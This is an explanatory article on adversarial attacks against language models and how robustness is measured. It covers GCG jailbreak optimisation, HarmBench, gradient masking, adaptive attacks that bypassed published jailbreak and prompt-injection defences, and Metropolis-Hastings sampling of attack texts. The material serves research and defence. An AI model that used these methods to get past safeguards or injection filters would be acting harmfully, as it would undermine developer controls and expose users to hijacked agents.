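# Bayesian adversarial attacks on language models and standard robustness evaluation

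## Adversarial text, robustness and Bayes' rule

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for text that makes the model fail. The failure may be trivial, such as a program that sorts film reviews labelling a favourable one negative, or serious, such as a chatbot complying with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers attack their own models to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when somebody is trying to break it. The usual test searches for one failing text per case and counts how often the search succeeds. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over something the tester does not know and update it based on how the model behaves.

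Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the practice to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such inputs for neural networks, and image classifiers became the standard targets. Researchers turned to text later and have found it harder to work with.

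### One word in a film review

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of an attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A version of BERT trained to label film reviews as positive or negative labelled the review "Great character interaction" positive. When an automatic attack replaced "Great" with "Gargantuan", a synonym in one sense of the word, the label changed to negative.

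BERT is here the target model, the model under attack (papers often call it the victim). The altered review is an adversarial text: an input that an attacker chose to make the target fail while meeting stated limits, such as keeping the original meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced this particular attack under the name TextFooler, write the definition as two conditions. If F(x) is the label that the target gives to a text x, then x′ is an adversarial version of x when

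F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where Sim scores the similarity of the two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker may accept. Morris and colleagues allow for any number of limits and sort them into four kinds: the new text should mean the same, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the old one, or not look doctored. An attack need not respect all four. "Gargantuan character interaction" appears in their paper as a breach of the last, since few people write like that.

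### Why text differs from images

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide that accompanies an open-source library of attacks on text models, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such a change. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so someone attacking a text model has to choose from a finite list of replacements, and a derivative gives at best a hint about which to try. A reader can also see any change to the text, and the change may alter its meaning.

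Attacks often change the correct label of a text. In another pair from Morris and colleagues, the attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label went from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the new text. Even survey articles present such changes as attacks. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) illustrates word-level attacks by swapping "excellent" for "terrible" in a product review, but a model is right to change its label after that swap.

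Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured the problem by showing 378 people original reviews and reviews attacked by nine word-swapping methods. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the attacked texts. Readers evidently disagree about some reviews even without an attack, so the 17-point gap is a better measure of the damage than the full 28% of attacked texts that were mislabelled. Accuracy also varied widely by method. Participants scored 85.9% on TextFooler's output, not significantly below the originals, but only 55.4% on the output of two other methods, little better than chance.

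Attacks succeed much less often when they must stay closer to the original meaning. Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler while requiring closer synonyms, closer sentence meanings and no new grammatical errors, and its success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The classifiers date from before 2025, so these figures are historical and are not estimates for a current model. But a success rate still depends by definition on the limits placed on the attack, so it is close to meaningless when reported without them.

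### What the attacker may change, see and spend

The threat model defines what the attacker may change, what they can see, and how many times they may run the model. For a film-review classifier, it might let the attacker replace up to three words with synonyms, see the classifier's scores, and run the classifier at most 100 times.

The choice of method depends most on what the attacker can see, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers with full knowledge of the target from attackers who can only submit inputs. An attacker who has the target's weights (the numbers set by training) can compute gradients, which are derivatives of the target's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. Gradients indicate which words matter and in what direction to change them. An attack is gradient-based if the attacker uses gradients to choose the changes.

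An attacker without access to a model's weights may still see its output scores, such as "positive, 0.93". TextFooler uses these scores to rank words by influence. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the score for the correct label drops, and starts by replacing the most influential word. BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews was 11.5% with this ranking and 68.3% when Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead.

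Attackers have the least information when they see only the model's output label. If that label is "positive", a deletion that lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.55 looks the same as one that does nothing. This setting is realistic because outside attackers often see no more than the label. Vassilev and colleagues defend tests with full access differently, as a way to probe a system against the worst case.

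The query budget, the number of times the attacker may run the target, can determine which of two attacks looks better. Morris and colleagues held the limits on meaning and grammar fixed and compared TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidate texts from the best of the old ones. TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% of film reviews with about 27 queries each, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% with more than 4,400 each.

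### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack makes the target fail within the attack's budget. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews and an older type of neural network. The network mislabelled 43 reviews before any attack, and the attack flipped 128 of the remaining 157, for an ASR of 81.5%. The network still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%, which is calculated over all 200 reviews rather than the 157 attacked.

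Models that write text are also harder to evaluate because the same input can produce a different answer each time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attacks that aimed to make Llama 2, a chatbot model of 2023, comply with requests it should refuse. The reported ASRs were 0.89 and 0.31, but the first attack was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request complied, while the second had only one response per request. If a single response complies with probability p, at least one of k independent responses complies with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, the expected ASR is therefore 0.01 with one response per request and 0.98 with 392.

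A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must also decide what counts as a failure. For film reviews the judge only compares the output with the known label, but for a chatbot it has to interpret the response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to eight automatic judges. On the 520 Llama 3 responses, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the judges, while one of the researchers, labelling by hand, arrived at 5.0%. The judge with the highest figure had flagged 34 responses that the human did not count, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. It also rated Llama 3 as significantly weaker than Llama 2, although the human labels show almost no difference. Both models predate 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but these kinds of judges are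 widely used in the field. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of a faulty judge into a formula. Let α be the true probability of failure, h the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts. Then the ASR comes out on average at

hα + f(1 − α).

Suppose the target fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but raises false alarms on 2% of the other responses. The expected ASR is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. False alarms make up a larger share of the ASR as failures become rarer.

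### Three claims that go by the name of robustness

A developer who calls a film-review classifier "robust to synonym swaps" could mean any of the following:

- no permitted input causes a failure;
- a given set of attacks found no failure;
- failure is rare when inputs come from a stated distribution.

Showing that no permitted input causes a failure requires a proof or an exhaustive check. Exhaustive checks are impractical even for short texts. A review of 20 words, each with four acceptable synonyms, has 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion. Formal verification tries to cover all of them at once with a mathematical argument. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the promising defences, but they also note that it requires a lot of computation and does not scale to large networks. It is far easier to show that a permitted input does cause a failure, because one adversarial text is enough.

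It is easy to show that certain attacks found nothing, but that result depends on the attacks as much as on the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that held up against weak attackers and then fell to stronger ones. In one study, researchers got past 13 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Morris and colleagues are suitably careful to say only that, under strict limits, models are relatively robust to *current* synonym attacks.

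A claim that failures are rare is meaningful only relative to a specified distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers specify it through a probabilistic threat model, which sets the criterion for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The ASR then estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from that distribution. Even a true claim that failures are rare can offer little assurance, because an attacker does not search at random. Suppose the classifier mislabels one in a billion of those 95 trillion reviews. A tester who draws a million versions at random has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure, yet there are about 95,000 failing versions for an attacker to find.

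### Bayes' rule and the four unknowns

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability after an observation. Multiply the probability that each possibility had beforehand by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescale the products so that they sum to one. In symbols, for a possibility h and an observation d,

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d), with p(d) = Σ p(d | h′) p(h′),

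where the sum runs over all the possibilities h′. The rule has four parts. The prior p(h) is the probability of a possibility before anyone has observed the target. The likelihood p(d | h) is the probability of the result given that possibility. The normalising constant p(d) is the sum of prior times likelihood, and the posterior p(h | d) is the reweighted probability that comes out.

In an attack, d can be a result the attacker wants rather than one already observed. Suppose three words could replace "great" in a favourable review. The prior reflects how naturally each word reads there, and the likelihood is the probability that the classifier labels the review "negative" with that word in place. The numbers are invented.

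| Replacement | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| grand | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| gargantuan | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The products sum to 0.15, the normalising constant. This means that if a writer picked replacements according to the prior, the classifier would fail 15% of the time. The posterior gives the probability that each word was responsible, given that the classifier failed. "Gargantuan" has the highest posterior probability despite its low prior, and the two more natural words have a fifth each. When the replacements are whole texts, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so attacks of this kind draw samples from the posterior instead of calculating it for every text.

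Not all "Bayesian" work on attacks applies the rule to the same unknown, and four of them occur in the literature.

- The attacking text: the prior favours texts that read naturally or meet the limits, and the posterior favours those among them that make the target fail.
- The target's response to untried texts: Bayesian optimisation, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the methods for attackers without inside knowledge, models the target's unknown scores and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next query.
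- The target's weights: in a Bayesian neural network, as Shaw and colleagues explain, each weight has a distribution instead of a single value, so an attacker faces a range of plausible targets at once.
- The failure rate: the tester begins with a distribution over the probability that the target fails on an input from a stated source, and updates it with the outcome of every trial.

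## Gradient-based attacks and standard robustness tests

An attacker who has the target model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible single-word swap from one gradient. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the model on each swap separately, which means about 600,000 runs for a 20-word review and a 30,000-word vocabulary. Several attacks in today's standard tests were developed from this method.

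### How a gradient ranks word swaps

A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient has one entry for each of those numbers, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. To estimate the effect of a swap, the attacker multiplies the difference between the two embeddings by the gradient:

estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient,

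where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the old word to the new one.

Take the favourable review "Great character interaction" again, and an attacker who wants the label "negative". Let the loss be −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to "negative" and ln is the natural logarithm, so the attacker wants the loss to fall. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough here. Suppose "great" has the embedding (1, 0), "grand" has (0, 1), and the gradient at "great" is (0.5, −1). The difference between the embeddings is (−1, 1), and the estimated change in loss is

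(−1)(0.5) + (1)(−1) = −1.5.

A third word, "fine", has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), and the same sum gives −0.75. The gradient therefore ranks "grand" first.

But suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.37 for the original review, which makes the loss 1. The loss then can't fall by 1.5, because −ln p can't go below zero. The estimate fails because the loss isn't linear. Suppose the loss at an embedding (a, b) is 1 + 0.5(a − 1) − b + 1.3b². The gradient at "great" is still (0.5, −1), because the last term is flat at b = 0, but that term grows quickly as b moves away from 0.

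| First word | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| grand | −1.50 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| fine | −0.75 | −0.43 | 0.56 |

"Fine" flips the label and "grand" doesn't, although the estimate for "grand" was twice as large. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidate texts, then test those on the target. They also need to check meaning and grammar separately, since the gradient of this loss measures neither.

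### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers. Its loss measures error on the correct label, so it picks the swap with the largest estimated increase in loss instead of the largest fall. It ranks all single swaps by running the target once and computing one gradient. To combine several swaps, it keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step and computes a new gradient for each.

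Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped characters. In one news story, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" changed the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. The researchers also swapped words in film reviews. When they required the new word to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, they found only 41 adversarial texts, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The gradient was as easy to compute as before, but few acceptable swaps made the classifier fail.

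Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used gradients to learn a probability distribution over texts. Their method, GBDA, stores a table of numbers with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Each row determines the probability of every token at that position. GBDA adjusts the table to minimise an average over texts drawn from it:

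average of [loss + λ₁ × unnaturalness + λ₂ × change in meaning].

One penalty measures unnaturalness by the text's improbability under a language model, the other compares the text's meaning with the original's, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. GBDA is both gradient-based and distributional, but its distribution differs from a posterior. The average has no term that favors variety, so the best solution may put all the probability on a single text.

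Drawing a word at random is a discrete choice, so gradients cannot pass through it. During training, GBDA instead feeds the target random blends of word embeddings. In the example above, an equal blend of "great" and "grand" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), which flips the label. But a real review must contain one word or the other, and neither flips it. After training, Guo and colleagues therefore draw whole texts from the distribution and test each on the target until one succeeds or they reach a limit.

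GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 1.8% on film reviews and from 95.1% to 3.5% on news stories. The learned distribution can also help attack a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Guo and colleagues learned distributions on GPT-2 and tried samples from them on BERT, using only BERT's labels. Accuracy on film reviews fell to 8.5% with an average of 116 queries per review, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler, which needs BERT's scores.

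By 2023 the targets were chatbots, which have no single wrong label for an attacker to aim at. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead chose a target opening t for the chatbot's reply, one that agrees to the request. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for added text that minimises

−log p(t | x),

where x is the whole input and p is the probability that the chatbot starts its reply with t. The objective leaves the rest of the reply open because a request can have many compliant answers. It relies on the chatbot continuing in the way it began. Like the attacker in the worked example, GCG uses the gradient for a shortlist and calculates the exact loss for candidates from it.

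GCG made Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, output 88 of 100 chosen strings exactly. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient-based method, succeeded on 25%, and GBDA on none, although GBDA had almost always succeeded against BERT. Texts that GCG found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots that Zou and colleagues could only query. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. All of these models are now obsolete.

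### Text optimisers in 2026

HotFlip, GBDA and GCG all try to find the permitted text with the lowest loss over a given set of inputs. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 such optimisers in *TROPT*, an open-source library, on four open models, including Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026. Each optimiser had the same amount of computation and used GCG's objective. They ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each one reached, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst).

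HotFlip ranked last by a significant margin, and GBDA was also among the lowest-ranked methods. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. The best optimiser was PAL, a variant of GCG that samples candidates slightly differently, at about 3. RAL, a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5, which was not significantly different from GCG. The gradient therefore improved PAL's rank by about two places, but RAL ranked about as well without one as GCG, which many benchmarks use as their standard gradient-based attack. RAL still needs the target's output probabilities, which an outside attacker may not have.

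The ranking by loss correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by how harmful the responses were, although a lower loss isn't a success in itself. The comparison covers only 15 requests per model, with three random starts each, and the optimisers weren't tuned for each target model. Ben-Tov and Sharif also varied the objective while keeping the optimiser fixed. On Gemma 3, a better choice of target reply raised the median success on new requests more than 1.5-fold. A weak result from GCG may therefore reflect its objective as much as the robustness of the target model.

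### HarmBench and the standard test

As attacks on chatbots multiplied, researchers tested them in incompatible ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Even how long a response testers let the target write could change the ASR by up to 30%. Their benchmark fixes such choices and has become the model for a standard robustness test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents it as a standardised framework.

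HarmBench starts from a list of 510 behaviours that a chatbot should refuse, 110 of which involve images. For each behaviour y, an attack produces test cases x₁ to x_N. The target responds to each one, and a judge c returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If f(x) is the target's response to x, then

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y).

The ASR for each pair of attack and target is an average over the behaviours. Researchers may use 100 of the behaviours to develop an attack or a defence, but must keep the other 410 for the final test.

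For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task and checked against responses labelled by hand. It counts even a clumsy attempt at a harmful task as a successful attack, so that a chatbot doesn't look safe merely because it is incompetent. Earlier judges were often much cruder. For example, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful unless the response contained a phrase from a fixed list, mostly stock refusals.

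To make testing more efficient, HarmBench has the target model choose the most probable next token at every step, so the same input always produces the same response. The test would therefore probably miss a harmful response that a deployed chatbot gives once in a hundred tries.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and found that every attack had a low ASR on at least one model and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. These models all date from before 2025, but ASR still varies as much between models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attack with an ASR of 2% on one model and 100% on three others. The attack's average over six models is 59%, which isn't close to its result on most of them.

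A developer also can't tell from each attack's ASR how much the attacks overlap. Three attacks that each succeed on 20 of 100 behaviours would all score 20%, whether they succeed on the same 20 behaviours or on 60 different ones. An attacker who tries all three would succeed on 20 behaviours in the first case and 60 in the second.

### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack may have a low ASR because a defence has made the gradient useless without removing the failures. This problem is called gradient masking.

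Suppose the developer of the film-review classifier adds a final step that rounds the probability of "negative" to 0 or 1. Every review keeps its label. But small changes in an embedding no longer change the score, so the gradient is zero and the formula estimates that every swap has zero effect. A tester who relied on those estimates would have no basis for choosing words and might conclude that the classifier had become far more robust. Yet trying "fine" would still flip the label. An attacker who knew about the rounding could also compute the gradient just before that step and recover the original ranking.

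One warning sign is an attack without gradients that beats a similar attack with them, since the extra information should help. Real cases are harder to diagnose than this suggests. Mazeika and colleagues' defence, R2D2, trains a chatbot on adversarial texts that GCG keeps updating as the chatbot changes. GCG's ASR on the resulting model was 5.9%, compared with about 30% on two versions of Llama 2, and GCG could no longer reach a low loss. R2D2 reduced the ASR of every attack tested, but helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG.

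Masking could produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise if the model had truly lost the failures that GCG tends to find but kept many of the others, which is closer to Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation. They conclude that developers may need to train against several different attacks. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by comparing estimated and actual changes in loss, as in the table of word swaps. Masking would make the estimates less accurate, whereas a model can become more robust without that happening.

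### Adaptive evaluation

Computing the gradient before the rounding step is a simple adaptive attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of language-model defences seldom include adaptive attacks. Developers mostly reuse a fixed set of known attack texts, or run a general-purpose method such as GCG with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

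They tested 12 published defences. Some of these aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a chatbot to do something its developer has forbidden. The others aim to stop prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email. The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add protective text to the model's input.
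- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to filter out suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Two were GCG and a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for texts that got past the defence. They also used a search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, as in a genetic algorithm, and a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work, so the results don't rank the defences.

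For the defences tested on AI agents, the table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed attack text with that of the adaptive search under the same conditions, on two models from 2025. The search had up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
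| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The weakness of a fixed attack is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini results. The fixed attack never succeeded against the undefended model, while the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the same cases. A developer who added any of these defences and then measured a 0% success rate with the fixed attack would therefore have learned nothing about whether the defence worked.

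Some defences did make the search less successful. Spotlighting lowered its ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and the PIGuard filter helped on both models. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close much of the gap on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2%, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning achieved 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ and 98% against RPO. It also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, although that defence had missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it.

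Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where it reached 96%, and they describe current gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable. Their results are strong evidence against the 12 defences but provide little evidence about the value of gradients. People were the most successful attackers. In the 29 cases where a comparison was possible, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each case and the search was run only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

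The success rate was far lower when counted per submitted text instead of per case. In one challenge, where MELON protected a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of the texts worked, although the participants as a group got past the defence.

Nasr and colleagues stress that surviving all these attacks would not prove a defence robust. They left out systems such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. These systems work only for some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar defences with attackers who know the rules that the defence enforces. The paper describes the outcome under a strong, optimised attack as still unknown.

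Some developers have begun to run adaptive tests on their own defences. *AttriGuard* (2026) introduces another defence for agents and tests it against an attacker that has a description of the defence, receives feedback on which actions it blocked, and may make 200 attempts per case. This test is much harder than a fixed list of texts, but it allows only a quarter as many attempts as the search by Nasr and colleagues.

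## Treating an attack as a probability distribution over texts

A standard attack stops once it finds a text that makes the target model fail. The tester then knows of one failure, but not how many others there are or whether anyone would write them. To find out, the tester can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the input was x, given that the target failed.

### The posterior over texts

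For any text x, the answer is

P(x | failure) = P(failure | x) P(x) / Z, with Z = Σ P(failure | x′) P(x′),

where P(failure | x) is the likelihood and Z, the normalising constant, is a sum over all texts x′. The prior P(x) does the work of the limits on the attack. It is high for texts that read naturally and stay close to the original, and a strict limit, such as a minimum similarity, amounts to a prior of zero for every text that breaks it.

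Suppose a developer uses a chatbot to label film reviews. Its answers vary from run to run, so each text has a failure probability between 0 and 1. The review "Great character interaction" has three permitted paraphrases, and the prior probability of each is the share of writers who would choose it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Paraphrase | Prior | Failure probability | Prior × failure probability | Posterior |
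|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "The characters interact brilliantly" | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| Formal: "The interplay of the characters is accomplished" | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.46 |
| Slangy: "The characters are wickedly good together" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.49 |

The products sum to Z = 0.0194, so the chatbot mislabels 1.94% of reviews if people write according to the prior. A worst-case test would give 95%, the failure rate of the slangy version, which is the right figure for an attacker who can choose the wording.

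The posterior also shows which texts cause the failures. The chatbot fails about a tenth as often on the formal version as on the slangy one, but people write the formal version nine times as often, so the formal version causes nearly as many failures. If the developer fixed the slangy version completely, the worst-case failure rate would fall from 95% to 10%, while the failure rate for ordinary writers would only halve, to 0.99%.

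### One best text or many samples

An attacker who wants a single text can look for the peak of the posterior. Z is the same for every text, so the peak is the text that minimises

−log P(failure | x) − log P(x).

This is penalised optimisation, where the first term is the loss and −log P(x) plays the same role as GBDA's penalties for unnatural text and changed meaning. With natural logarithms, the total is 7.01 for the plain version, 4.71 for the formal one and 4.66 for the slangy one, so the optimiser returns the slangy version.

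The margin is tiny, and the result depends on how heavily the attacker weights the penalty. If the weight were 1.1 instead of 1, the optimiser would return the formal version. Sampling is less sensitive to the weight. An attacker who samples from the posterior gets the formal version 46% of the time and the slangy one 49% at a weight of 1, compared with 51% and 43% at a weight of 1.1.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft control systems already treat finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes both from finding the most likely failure. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, add the task of estimating the distribution over failures, which they treat as a posterior. They argue that methods designed to find one failure tend to converge on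 a single kind, such as the most extreme or the most likely. Their test systems are a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and a lunar lander, but the argument also applies to text.

### Metropolis-Hastings step by step

Metropolis-Hastings is an algorithm that draws samples from the posterior without Z, which nobody can add up for trillions of texts. It moves from text to text in a chain, and over a long run the share of steps spent on each text approaches that text's posterior probability. Let w(x) be the prior times the failure probability, and let x be the current text. Each step has three parts:

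1. Propose a new text x′ at random, usually by making a small change to x.
2. Compute the acceptance ratio r = [w(x′) g(x | x′)] / [w(x) g(x′ | x)], where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x and count x again.

The g terms correct for uneven proposals. Without them, texts that the algorithm proposes more often would be overrepresented in the sample. In the example, each step proposes one of the other two paraphrases with equal probability, so the g terms cancel.

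If the chain starts at the plain version and the algorithm proposes the slangy one, the ratio is 0.0095/0.0009, or about 10.6, so the chain moves. If the algorithm then proposes the formal version, the ratio is 0.0090/0.0095, or 0.947, and the chain moves with a probability of 94.7%. If it proposes the plain version instead, the ratio is 0.0009/0.0095, and the chain moves with a probability of only 9.5%.

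These rules work because, once the chain has settled, it moves between any two texts equally often in each direction. The chain is at the slangy version 49% of the time, proposes the plain one in half of those steps and accepts 9.5% of the proposals, so about 2.3% of all steps go from slangy to plain. It is at the plain version 4.6% of the time, proposes the slangy one in half of those steps and always accepts, so about 2.3% of all steps also go from plain to slangy.

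The tester has to count the current text again whenever a proposal is rejected. A tester who recorded only the moves would see the plain version 8% of the time instead of 5%. Z cancels because it appears on both the top and bottom of the ratio, so the tester can compute the ratio without knowing Z but needs another method to estimate it.

Two steps after starting from the plain version, this chain has probabilities of 4.9%, 46.2% and 48.9% of being at the three paraphrases, already close to the posterior. However, it can reach any paraphrase in one step, unlike a chain that changes one word at a time in a long review.

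### The Metropolis-Hastings attack

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used this algorithm to attack text classifiers. Their weight for a text is

w(x) = LM(x) × C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the probability of the text under a language model and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label ỹ. This has the form of a prior times a likelihood, with two qualifications.

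One difficulty is that C is a score, while most classifiers output the label with the highest score. If the chatbot in the example did that, it would never mislabel the formal version, whose failure probability is 0.10, yet nearly half of the samples would still be that version. Weighting texts by whether they actually cause a failure would give every harmless text a weight of zero, so the weights would not show which changes bring the chain closer to a failure. Delecki and colleagues have the same difficulty with their simulations and replace the yes-or-no condition with a smooth function of the distance to failure. Less smoothing brings the result closer to the true distribution over failures but makes it harder for a gradient-based sampler to explore.

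The prior rewards fluency but not closeness to the original text. In one test, the classifier had to decide whether a statement follows from a description of a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral", which is correct for the new statement.

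The attack goes through a text word by word and proposes replacements, insertions and deletions. For replacements and insertions, language models shortlist 30 words that fit the context, and the attack picks among them in proportion to the weights of the resulting texts. Zhang and colleagues also built a gradient-guided version that only replaces words. It multiplies each word's shortlist score by the cosine similarity between the gradient and the change in embedding. HotFlip's estimate uses the same two vectors, but cosine similarity ignores their lengths and compares only their directions. In principle, the gradient affects how quickly the chain finds failures but not the posterior, because the g terms correct for the altered proposals.

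Gradients are hard to use in a sampler for text. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) explains that the standard gradient-based samplers in Bayesian statistics were built for continuous quantities, and text is discrete. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier adaptations of these samplers to text all failed to sample correctly from their stated distributions. It introduced "faithful" samplers, which approach the stated distribution in the long run, and they produced text that was more fluent and better met the requirements set for it. The paper concerns text generation in general, but an attacker who relies on a gradient-based sampler has the same problem.

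Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 film reviews and 500 pairs of sentences that the targets had classified correctly. Both targets were small neural networks, with accuracies of 83.1% and 81.1%. The baseline was a 2018 genetic algorithm that doesn't use gradients. Every attack could run the target up to 6,000 times per text.

| Attack | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries | Sentence pairs: success | Sentence pairs: queries |
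|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 98.7% | 1,428 | 76.8% | 972 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 98.7% | 1,372 | 86.6% | 682 |
| Metropolis-Hastings with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 88.6% | 525 |

On film reviews, Metropolis-Hastings without gradients matched the genetic algorithm's success rate with only 4% fewer queries. Adding gradients cut the queries by almost half. On sentence pairs, sampling raised the success rate by ten points even without gradients, but the comparison favours sampling because the genetic algorithm chose replacements with similar embeddings, while the Metropolis-Hastings attack could change the meaning, as in the car example.

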